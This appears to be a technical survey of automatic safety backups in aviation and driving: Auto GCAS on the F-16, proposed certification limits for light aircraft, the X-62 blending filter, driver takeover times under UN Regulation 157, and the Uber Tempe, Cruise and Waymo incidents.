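| Lockheed Martin | Undated | 12 | 13 |

These counts probably come from one running tally at different times. The last three each have one more pilot than aircraft, which would fit a single save of a two-seater. Lockheed Martin's text looks older than its count because it describes the system's introduction on the F-35 in June 2019 as a plan. Most likely, somebody updated only the number. The system is still in use, and the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes upgrades to it in May 2026 but gives no newer count.

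Determining whether the automatic system saved an aircraft takes some reconstruction of the event. In one case that Shapiro describes, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His jet fell from over 3 miles to under 4,400 ft before it rolled upright and climbed. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, couldn't tell whether the student or the system had pulled up until they reviewed the cockpit recording. Claims that the system saved an aircraft are more believable because it acts only when a pilot has almost no time left. Still, the pilot in the first save was conscious and pulled 7 g himself. Air Force Magazine gives two heights for that recovery, just over 500 ft and 1,680 ft.

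The laboratory also estimates that Auto GCAS could prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions, but the count of saves is not enough to test this estimate. At that rate, the system would prevent about 74% of all F-16 pilot deaths, since ground collisions account for 75% of them. Shapiro cites a separate Air Force forecast that the system would save 10 lives and more than 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life. The count of lives saved had passed 10 by July 2020. The forecast may have been too low, or some of the pilots counted as saved might have recovered or ejected without the system.

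An F-16 equipped with Auto GCAS crashed in South Korea on 6 May 2023. According to the Air Force investigation, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024), a partial electrical failure began 11 seconds after take-off and disabled Auto GCAS and the inertial navigation system in less than 30 seconds. The pilot was flying in cloud with two horizon displays that disagreed, and he received no warning that the instruments had failed. He became disoriented and ejected safely at 710 ft. The same fault disoriented the pilot and disabled the backup meant for disoriented pilots, which is the kind of common cause that Littlewood and Rushby warn about.

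Two fatal F-16 crashes in late 2014 are evidence of the need for a backup rather than of its failure. A pilot whom Auto GCAS had saved wrote that both might have been preventable if the Air Force had introduced the system earlier.

The counts of saves can't give a success rate because none comes with the number of equipped aircraft that hit the ground or the number of unnecessary takeovers. According to Shapiro, the Air Force halted the programme in the 1990s because of accident data that also lacked denominators. In 2003, the pilot and physician Pete Mapes added flying hours to the data and found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated.

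### Acceptable failure rates for light aircraft

*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) proposes a way to certify a similar system for single-engine piston aircraft of up to 6,000 lb (2,700 kg). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored the work, but it isn't FAA policy.

A light aircraft can't use the fighter's trigger, because certified autopilots generally command less than 2 g and a gentler recovery has to begin earlier. In the earlier example of a 60° dive at 250 m/s, a 2 g pull-up would need about 2,580 m of altitude instead of 750 m. Light aircraft fly much more slowly, but their pilots have less practice at recovering from a dive. Based on limited flight tests, LeClair and colleagues consider it acceptable to take over from a disoriented civilian pilot with 4 to 10 seconds of reaction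 time left. They also found that choosing among several escape paths can keep nuisance rates low without high g.

A nuisance activation occurs when the system works as designed but acts when it isn't needed, for example slightly too early. An erroneous activation has no obvious reason or comes from a fault, such as a nonexistent mountain in the terrain database. A pilot can safely ignore a nuisance activation but may have to stop an erroneous one quickly.

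| Event | Proposed severity | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance activation | Minor | 1 in 1,000 flight hours when cruising at least 1,000 ft above mountains; 1 in 10 hours when flying continuously at the minimum clearance |
| Erroneous activation that creates a risk of collision | Hazardous | 1 in 10,000 flight hours near airports; 1 in 100,000 en route |
| Attempted recovery that fails to clear the terrain | Catastrophic | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |

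The most severe event has one of the loosest limits because the aircraft was already about to crash. But a limit of one in 1,000 makes little sense per flight hour. Fatal accidents of every kind in US general aviation occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, so a system that never prevented a crash would easily meet it. Elsewhere, LeClair and colleagues apply the same figure to the moment of takeover, which sets a demanding requirement that no more than one recovery in 1,000 may fail.

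The limits on erroneous activations are also looser than they may appear. If one in ten of the erroneous activations permitted en route led to a fatal crash, the fatal accident rate would rise by one per million hours, about a tenth of the present rate. The proposal therefore depends on pilots recognising a false takeover and disconnecting the system. LeClair and colleagues expect this to work well in daylight and clear weather. In cloud, the pilot has to check other instruments first, and a takeover near the ground may not leave enough time.

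To judge the overall effect, they use a risk ratio, borrowed from systems that prevent mid-air collisions:

risk ratio = (collisions it can't prevent + failed recoveries + collisions it causes) / collisions without the system.

Suppose 100 aircraft would hit the ground without the system. With it, 10 crash in situations it isn't designed for, 5 crash despite an attempted recovery, and 2 crash because of a false takeover. The ratio of crashes with the system to crashes without it is 17/100 = 0.17. (One sentence in LeClair and colleagues' text inverts the ratio, but their formulas define it this way.) A ratio below 1 means fewer collisions overall, but a system that prevented 50 crashes and caused 40 would also have a ratio below 1, at 0.9. LeClair and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX and argue that designers must not only prevent collisions but also separately minimise those a safety system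 causes.

LeClair and colleagues tested NASA software connected to a commercial autopilot over 53 flights and 61.3 hours. They report few nuisance activations, successful recoveries in recreated accidents, and critical deficiencies in the software. Even with no nuisance activations, 61.3 hours would show with 95% confidence only that they happen less than about once in 20 hours, which is far short of showing a rate below once in 1,000 hours. They say that flight tests are unlikely to be enough and call for large numbers of randomised simulations.

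*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (2025) reports a less favourable nuisance result for a version tuned to a light aircraft. The FAA project found very strong protection but also "prominent nuisance" that needed further tuning. Differences between software versions or test conditions may explain the disagreement, but the software has not yet been shown to have a consistently low nuisance rate.

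Existing rules are another obstacle. The manual for one common autopilot on the Piper Cherokee requires the pilot to disengage it below 800 ft, or below 200 ft on approach. A system that prevents ground collisions has to work below those heights, so manufacturers would need approval for an emergency exception.

### The ASTM standard for runtime assurance

NASA's developers intended their software to follow ASTM International's F3269 standard for designing runtime assurance systems. The 2017 edition covered unmanned aircraft. The 2021 edition changed the title to cover aircraft systems in general and include the term "run-time assurance".

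F3269 surrounds the unverified complex function with protective components: an input manager that supplies trustworthy data, a safety monitor, one or more recovery functions (the backups) and a switch. A safety assessment determines the design assurance level, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check a component. The protective components have to meet that level, but the complex function doesn't. A carefully verified backup with an unverified monitor would therefore not comply. LeClair and colleagues arrive at level C, the middle of five levels, for their light-aircraft system.

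A published standard becomes a means of compliance only when a regulator accepts it as a way to show that an aircraft meets the rules. LeClair and colleagues cite the 2021 edition of F3269 as the basis of the NASA software's architecture, but their roadmap lists only other documents as guidance for demonstrating compliance. These cover autopilots, failure analysis, terrain warnings, mid-air collision avoidance and digital databases.

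### Blending the pilot's commands on the X-62 VISTA

Auto GCAS waits and then takes over completely, whereas *Guardrails*, a filter flown on the X-62 VISTA (a modified F-16), takes over gradually. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe 14 test scenarios over five flights in September 2024. To their knowledge, this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

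The filter computes the command u from the pilot's command and the backup's:

u = (1 − λ) u_pilot + λ u_backup, with λ = e^(−β max(0, h)).

Here h is the smallest safety margin along the simulated backup path, as in backup barrier functions, and β sets how abruptly control shifts. If β were 0.01 per foot, the backup's share λ would be about 5% at a margin of 300 ft, 37% at 100 ft and 100% at zero. In the theory, this blending is enough for safety because the backup has complete control at the boundary. The filter doesn't need the standard barrier method's sensitivity matrix, so for the VISTA model's eight state variables it solves 8 equations instead of 72.

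The backup was a level 180° turn, which keeps the aircraft away from both a geofence and the altitude limits. Test pilots deliberately tried to break the limits:

- With a limit of 4 g, a pilot pulled hard on the stick. The filter's command stayed within the limit, but the measured load briefly exceeded it by a fraction of a g.
- With a floor of 18,700 ft and a ceiling of 22,700 ft, a pilot tried to fly through both. The aircraft stayed between them, and the pilot always kept part of the control.
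- At a geofence, the filter turned the aircraft parallel to the boundary. The pilot then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds, but the backup had almost complete control and prevented this.
- In a ten-minute test with a geofence, an altitude floor and g limits, the pilot attacked the limits repeatedly. The aircraft never crossed the geofence or the floor, though it again slightly exceeded the g limits.

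Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate on the test scenarios, evidently counting runs with the small g violations as successes. They attribute the violations to a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands. The model also treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind, so the formal guarantee doesn't directly cover the real jet. It also leaves out changes in airspeed, although the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests.

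Blending retained some of the problems of hard switching. When the pilot kept pushing towards an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted back and forth. A more abrupt blend would reduce this, but would leave the pilot less control. The filter also began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor. Under the blending formula, opposing commands could also cancel out. If the pilot rolls left to escape and the backup commands a right roll at the same rate, an equal blend produces no roll until the margin shrinks further.

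The flights show that the filter can run on a real fighter and resist a hostile pilot. They give little basis for preferring it to a switching filter, which takes over fully, because Singletary and colleagues did not fly one for comparison. Singletary runs 3Laws, a company that develops safety software based on this research. Although the VISTA can fly under AI control, a human flew all of these tests.

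### False sensor data on Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas Flight 72 pitched nose-down at 37,000 ft, and again a few minutes later. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found in its 2011 final report that the flight-control computers had pitched the aircraft down in response to a danger that did not exist. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. Many of the injured had not been wearing seat belts.

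The aircraft had three units that measured its motion through the air. One of them began sending brief bursts of false data, including values for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The computers automatically push the nose down if this angle becomes too large, because the wing would otherwise stall.

The computers compared readings from the three units and normally rejected a false value. When one reading jumped, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if a second false spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers could accept it as real. The other two units were working and provided enough good data to avoid the error, so the fault lay partly in how the software combined the data. Airbus later redesigned that part of the software.

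LeClair and colleagues recommend that a ground-collision system go into standby when its position, altitude or airspeed data become too inaccurate. This would help if the software detected that the data were bad. The computers on Flight 72 had a check for bad data, but it failed because of the timing of the spikes.

The investigators knew of no other case in which this weakness had caused a pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. LeClair and colleagues propose a limit of one dangerous erroneous activation per 100,000 hours en route, which would allow 280 over the same number of hours. Their limit is for aircraft with only a few seats, for which regulators accept higher failure rates than for large airliners. But the people on Flight 72 were injured far above the ground, where the proposed scheme would rate an erroneous activation as less severe because the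 aircraft is unlikely to hit anything.

The separation between the collision system and the autopilot might limit such injuries in a light aircraft. LeClair and colleagues assume that the autopilot applies its normal limits to every command, even an extreme one from a faulty collision system. A false alarm would then cause an unwanted climb or turn at ordinary autopilot rates. The Airbus protection controlled the elevators directly and moved them forcefully enough to throw people against the ceiling.

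## Experiments and crash investigations on human drivers as the fallback

In many automated cars, software drives and the person in the driver's seat is the backup policy, the reverse of an F-16 with Auto GCAS, where a person flies and a machine is the backup. Unlike a braking controller, a person may be distracted when danger arises, for example by reading a text message.

The engineering body SAE International defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, in its standard J3016. Levels 2 to 4 differ in who watches the road and who steps in when the automation can't continue.

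| Level | Who monitors the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (partial automation) | The driver | The driver, at any moment and perhaps without warning |
| 3 (conditional automation) | The system | The driver, after a request from the system |
| 4 (high automation) | The system | The system, which brings the car to a minimal risk condition |

A Level 2 driver must monitor the road and serve as the backup, while a Level 3 driver may stop watching but must still be able to take over.

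### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers the Automated Lane Keeping System, a Level 3 function. The system works only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original text limited it to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place.

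A driver takeover begins with a "transition demand":

1. The car shows a visual signal and adds a sound or a vibration. It suspends any film or game on its built-in displays and keeps driving.
2. Within 4 s, the warning becomes stronger and includes something the driver can feel, such as a vibration or a brief jolt of the brakes.
3. If the driver has not responded, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 s after the demand. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It stops on the hard shoulder if it can get there safely, and otherwise in its own lane.
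4. The system then switches itself off, and the driver can't use it again until the next time the engine starts.

A car that holds 130 km/h (about 36 m/s) for the full 10 s covers 361 m. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another 9 s and 163 m, so the car stops about 19 s and 524 m after the demand. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand has to come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. For roadworks or missing lane markings, the demand comes when the car detects them.

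If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver, braking fully if necessary. It may also start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately if there is a severe fault.

The system must also check that the driver is available to take over. It looks for at least two signs of this within the past 30 s, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it finds fewer than two, it warns the driver and issues a transition demand within 15 s. Unbuckling the seat belt or leaving the seat for more than a second also triggers a demand.

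The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation, which came into force in January 2021. In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, updated in May 2026, describes these systems as among the first of their kind to become commercially available. Approval lets a manufacturer sell a car with such a system but doesn't require it to start or continue selling one.

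### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the time from the takeover request, or from the start of the hazard if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 group averages from these studies ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s, with a mean of 2.72 s.

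Many of the studies compared two conditions directly. The table gives the average differences.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard or system limit | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| A request to take over, compared with none | −0.58 s |
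| Second takeover in the experiment, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or by vibration, compared with a visual signal only* | −1.41 s |

(* Five or fewer studies.)

Drivers took longer to take over when they had more time, so takeover time reflects how fast they think they need to act as well as how fast they can. Across all the studies, takeover time averaged 2.25 s in highly urgent situations, 3.03 s in moderately urgent ones and 3.95 s in those with little urgency. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, participants who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 s. In another, participants who saw a 60-second countdown took 19.8 s.

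*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) examines non-emergency transitions to manual control. According to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 26 drivers aged 20 to 52 drove a simulated car at 70 mph (113 km/h), with and without a secondary task. They needed between 1.9 s and 25.7 s to take control. Drivers with a secondary task responded more slowly, and their times varied more.

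The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* reports that these drivers received a takeover request every 30 to 45 s, so they had good reason to expect one. Some still took a long time to take over, so the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) advises designers to plan for the whole range of takeover times, not just the average.

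Zhang and colleagues' averages don't show much of this range. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a set of slides on the meta-analysis, Martens and Zhang (2020) note that individual drivers could have been much slower than their group's average, and that collisions come from these outliers. Slower groups also tended to vary more, with a correlation of 0.82 between a group's average and its standard deviation.

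At 130 km/h, these times correspond to the following distances.

| Time | What it represents | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 s | Fastest group average in the meta-analysis | 25 m |
| 1.9 s | Fastest response in Eriksson and Stanton's study | 69 m |
| 2.72 s | Mean of all group averages | 98 m |
| 3.61 s | Average for groups holding a device | 130 m |
| 10 s | Earliest normal start of a minimum risk manoeuvre | 361 m |
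| 19.79 s | Slowest group average in the meta-analysis | 715 m |
| 25.7 s | Slowest response in Eriksson and Stanton's study | 928 m |

Under Regulation 157, a driver who took 25.7 s to resume control could do so more than 6 s after the car had stopped. But the stronger warning after 4 s would probably have sped up most drivers, and Eriksson and Stanton's participants had no reason to hurry.

### Taking the wheel and understanding the road

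A driver can grab the wheel without knowing what is wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe several stages of a takeover: noticing the signal, understanding it, choosing a response, moving the hands and feet into position, and acting. The interval they measure ends with the driver's first action, whether or not it was the right one.

Suppose a car travelling at 130 km/h requests a takeover 7 s before it would reach a stationary lorry 253 m away. The car leaves all braking to the driver. If the driver brakes at 5 m/s² after 2.72 s, the car stops about 24 m short of the lorry. If the driver needs one more second to work out that the lorry isn't moving, the car hits it at about 39 km/h. If the driver touched the wheel after 2.72 s in both cases, the recorded takeover time would be the same.

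Longer warnings seem to lead to slower but better takeovers, according to an earlier review of 11 studies cited by Zhang and colleagues. The reviewers judged anything under 7 s too short for a fully distracted driver. Another review, of 17 studies, considered 10 s adequate but noted that this also depends on the driver's state and the situation.

Regulation 157 partly accounts for the fact that a driver can hold the wheel without paying attention. During a transition demand, taking hold of the wheel doesn't switch the system off unless the system also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example from a gaze towards the road or the mirrors. A driver can also override the system by steering firmly, or by holding the wheel and using the pedals. Gaze is only a proxy for attention, because a driver can look at a lorry for a second before realising that it isn't moving.

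### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Zhang and colleagues found that simulator realism had no significant effect on takeover time, but they grouped the five real-car studies with 40 that used moving simulators. Their result therefore mainly compares simple simulators with elaborate ones, and provides little evidence on whether takeover times in simulators match those on real roads.

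Participants in a simulator know that they can't be hurt, which could make them slower to take over than they would be on a road. But they have usually come to be tested, which probably makes them faster, and many get quicker with practice because they take over more than once in a session. An owner whose car has driven without trouble for six months hasn't had that practice. Zhang and colleagues also left out drowsiness and the length of the automated drive because many of the studies didn't report them.

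The comparisons probably apply to real driving better than the absolute times do. A driver holding a phone is likely to be slower than one with free hands on a real motorway as well, but 2.72 s is a poor estimate of how long a surprised owner needs to take over.

### Bainbridge on the person left as backup

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge studied the same arrangement in factories and power plants, where automatic controllers ran the process and people stood by for emergencies. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that designers who automate a job because they consider people unreliable leave those people with the parts that are too hard to automate. Automation also takes away the everyday work that would have prepared them.

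Physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, but after a long time spent only monitoring, they may overshoot and correct repeatedly, as a beginner does. The process is also likely to be faulty when the operator has to take over, so they need more skill than usual.

Knowledge also fades, and an operator needs time to learn what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which someone who has to take over within seconds can't do.

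People also can't effectively monitor a machine for long if it hardly ever fails. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Automatic alarms can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails.

The remedies Lisanne Bainbridge proposed in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) included regular manual control and simulator practice. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and inexpensive. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice.

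### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo controlled by experimental software. Its operator had to watch the road and intervene in emergencies, much like a Level 2 driver.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timeline based on the car's data and footage from a camera in the cabin.

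| Time before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her previous movements each time | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognises an emergency but holds back braking for a second, without an alert | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
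| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengages when the operator steers | Turns the wheel at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

Bainbridge's point about monitoring fits this crash well. While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she kept her phone. In the last three minutes, she looked there 23 times. The NTSB called this prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people watch a system less carefully when it rarely fails. It also cited driver inattention and overreliance on automation in two earlier crashes involving Level 2 cars.

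The half-hour limit explains less here, because the operator was streaming a video for the entire trip rather than gradually losing attention. Uber could have noticed this kind of behavior through the cameras in its cars, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, the company had also stopped putting a second operator in each car.

This case does not support Bainbridge's argument about lost skill. The operator had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB ruled out her driving experience and knowledge of the system as factors. Even a highly skilled driver could have done little in the final second.

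The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 s to notice the pedestrian and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. The car came out of a bend 74 m from the point of impact at about 20 m/s and needed about 22 m to stop under full braking, so a driver who first saw the pedestrian there had about 2.6 s to start braking. That margin may have been narrow, since urgent takeovers in Zhang and colleagues' data took 2.25 s on average. However, Uber required operators to keep one foot over the brake pedal, which should have made them faster.

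About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 s later. In the crash, the alert came 0.2 s before impact, too late for any driver to respond. A single response is weak evidence, but it suggests that the lack of an earlier alert mattered, as well as her distraction.

### Watching the driver, warning earlier or braking automatically

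Driver monitoring addresses inattention. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed a system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. Such a system could have detected the Tempe operator's inattention, since seven of her last 23 glances at the console lasted at least 3 s. Monitoring can't restore lost skills, and it may miss a driver who is facing the road but thinking about something else.

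Longer warnings help when the system can identify the problem early enough, which is possible for a motorway exit but difficult for an obstacle. The long-range radar on Uber's car had a range of up to 180 m, which a car at 130 km/h covers in 5 s. At that speed, a 10 s warning of a stationary obstacle would need sensors that reliably detect it from more than 361 m away. Regulation 157 therefore makes the car, not the driver, responsible for stopping behind an obstacle in its lane.

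The evidence from Tempe is strongest for automatic braking. Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two radar systems might have interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested a standard car of the same model with a moving dummy and a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

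Uber's software had held back emergency braking because the company worried that false alarms could cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. That choice reduced nuisance takeovers by relying on a human who wasn't watching. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 m from the pedestrian and needed about 21 m to stop, so immediate full braking might just have been enough. After the crash, Uber gradually removed the one-second braking delay and kept Volvo's braking system active during tests.

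A slow driver is less dangerous if the car can stop itself. If nobody responds to a transition demand, the result may be an interrupted journey instead of a crash, although a car stopped in a motorway lane is also a hazard. The driver still matters if the automation or the car itself has a severe fault. Under Regulation 157, a system that can't meet its normal requirements in such a case should still aim to return control safely to the driver. Bainbridge's advice was stricter for failures that develop within seconds. She said designers should build a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, or not build the process at all if the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

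## Incident records of automated vehicles that bring themselves to a stop

A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so its software has to bring it to a stopped state called a minimal risk condition. The driving that leads to this state is called the minimal risk manoeuvre.

The official definition of a minimal risk condition has become less strict. The January version of *Minimal risk condition* (2020), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, required a state that minimised the likelihood of a collision. The June version requires a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. This is easier to meet, because a car rarely has enough information to show that no other stopping place would be safer. The United Nations rules of 2026 use the term "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises vehicle rule documents, lists late amendments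 that replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

Standing still is a terminal safe set only in a limited sense, because a stationary car can still be hit by other traffic and may block an ambulance.

### Where to stop

In July 2024, ISO published the international standard ISO 23793-1, which classifies the manoeuvres that light vehicles with Level 3 to 5 automation use to bring themselves to a stop (ISO, 2024). The standard gives test procedures for the two simplest, the straight stop and the in-lane stop. In August 2024, ISO registered a project for a second part, on stopping on the road shoulder.

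A straight stop doesn't require the car to follow its lane, which makes it useful after a steering failure but dangerous on a bend. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 100 km/h takes 96 m to stop. If the bend has a radius of 500 m and the lane is 3.5 m wide, a 1.8 m wide car that goes straight from the middle of the lane starts to leave it after about 29 m, or roughly one second.

| Option | What must still work | What risk remains |
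|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Braking | Leaving the lane on a bend; a collision from behind |
| In-lane stop | Braking, steering and lane detection | A collision from behind; a blocked lane |
| Stop on the shoulder | The same, plus a clear view of the traffic alongside and a free space | A collision while changing lanes; fast traffic close to the parked car |
| Leaving the road to park | Almost every driving function, possibly for several minutes | A second fault on the way |
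| Finishing the trip at reduced speed | Every driving function, though some may work less well | A second fault; a slow car in fast traffic |

Finishing the trip counts as a minimal risk condition only once the car has stopped at the end of it. The other options could all meet the UN rules, according to proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under the guidance, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing, but the manoeuvre and the stopping place depend on the situation and what the car can still do.

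The best choice depends on how dangerous it is to keep moving compared with standing still. If the crash risk is r_m per second while the car moves and r_s per second while it stands, the total is approximately

r_m × t_m + r_s × t_s,

where t_m and t_s are the times spent moving and standing. Suppose a car needs 7 s to stop in its lane or 30 s to reach the shoulder, and a crew takes 20 minutes to collect it from either place. Standing in the lane carries a risk of one in a million per second, and standing on the shoulder a tenth of that. With a minor fault, moving carries a risk of five in a million per second. The totals are then about 1,235 crashes per million stops in the lane and 270 on the shoulder.

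Now suppose the car has lost most of its sensors, and moving carries a crash risk of 100 in a million per second. The in-lane stop causes 1,900 crashes per million, and the shoulder stop causes 3,120. A fixed rule to clear the lane whenever possible would therefore be wrong for some faults.

### What makes the car stop

ISO 23793-1 does not cover how a car decides to start the manoeuvre because, ISO explains, there are many possible causes and the industry has no agreed way to classify them. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, a British paper for the UN working group includes among the causes collisions, faults, leaving the permitted conditions, a driver's failure to take over, and "remote termination", in which somebody disables the system from a distance.

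Component faults are often the easiest to detect. A computer that stops sending its regular status signal has probably failed, and a wheel that turns at a different speed from the others suggests a problem with the wheel, its sensor or its grip on the road.

The permitted conditions, called the operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and times for which the developer designed the system. The car can compare its position with a map and plan to stop before it reaches the edge of its area. Fog gives less warning because it can thicken while the car is driving.

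Collisions with people can be hard to detect from a car's motion alone. If a 2,000 kg car travelling at 8 m/s strikes a 70 kg pedestrian and carries them along, it slows by only about 0.27 m/s. Ordinary braking at 3 m/s² slows it by the same amount in about a tenth of a second. The car therefore also has to use its cameras and other sensors to determine what it hit and where that person or object is now.

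Uncertainty about the scene is the least definite trigger. A car with working sensors may still be unable to determine whether a police officer is waving it through a junction. It can slow down, wait, or request help from a person at a control centre.

In another paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the British government divides the work of remote staff into four categories. Remote termination disables the system, fleet management only observes it, remote assistance gives it information, and remote driving puts a person in control. During remote assistance, the car still drives itself and must be able to stay safe if no answer arrives.

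Driverless cars have backup braking and steering and a second computer that can stop the car after a fault, ideally with separate power supplies. How long the car should keep driving after a fault depends on how likely the backups are to fail too. If the remaining brake system fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that it fails during a one-minute pull-over is about one in six million, compared with one in 200,000 over a half-hour trip. Both figures assume that whatever broke the first system hasn't also damaged the second.

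### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 ft (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

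Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's January 2024 report includes a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. According to Exponent, the car detected the collision but misjudged the pedestrian's position and classified the collision as a side impact. The software responded to such impacts by moving the car out of traffic. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the car's side cameras throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

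The car ended the manoeuvre because it detected an apparent vehicle fault, not because it recognised a person underneath. One of its wheels began to turn at a different speed from the others, and the software treated the difference as a fault and stopped the car immediately. The collision trigger should never have started the manoeuvre. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

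In this failure, the monitor raised an alarm and the car carried out the selected manoeuvre as programmed, but the manoeuvre added to the injuries. The case therefore doesn't fit well among the missed triggers, late triggers and failed recoveries that account for harm a backup didn't prevent. Moving out of traffic is sensible after a scraped door, when the risk of moving is low, but almost any movement is worse than blocking the lane if a person is under the car. After a collision, a car should therefore have good evidence that nobody is beneath or against it before it moves.

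Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that the car would stay where it was after a similar collision. In the recall, the company estimated that the old software could have caused another such collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary test driving could easily miss an event that rare, but a staged test with a dummy under the car could have revealed the problem much sooner.

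The official record was also incomplete at first, because Cruise's initial written report to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff had played or tried to play the full video to officials without pointing out the second movement, and that poor internet connections had probably interfered with the video in some meetings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

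### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected as many as 130,000 customers (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark, and videos showed driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. According to Axios's *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city and suspended its service that evening.

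Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle stops and then takes its turn. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask for a "confirmation check" before it proceeds. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Some cars waited a long time for an answer and added to the congestion. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of signals at which cars got stuck.

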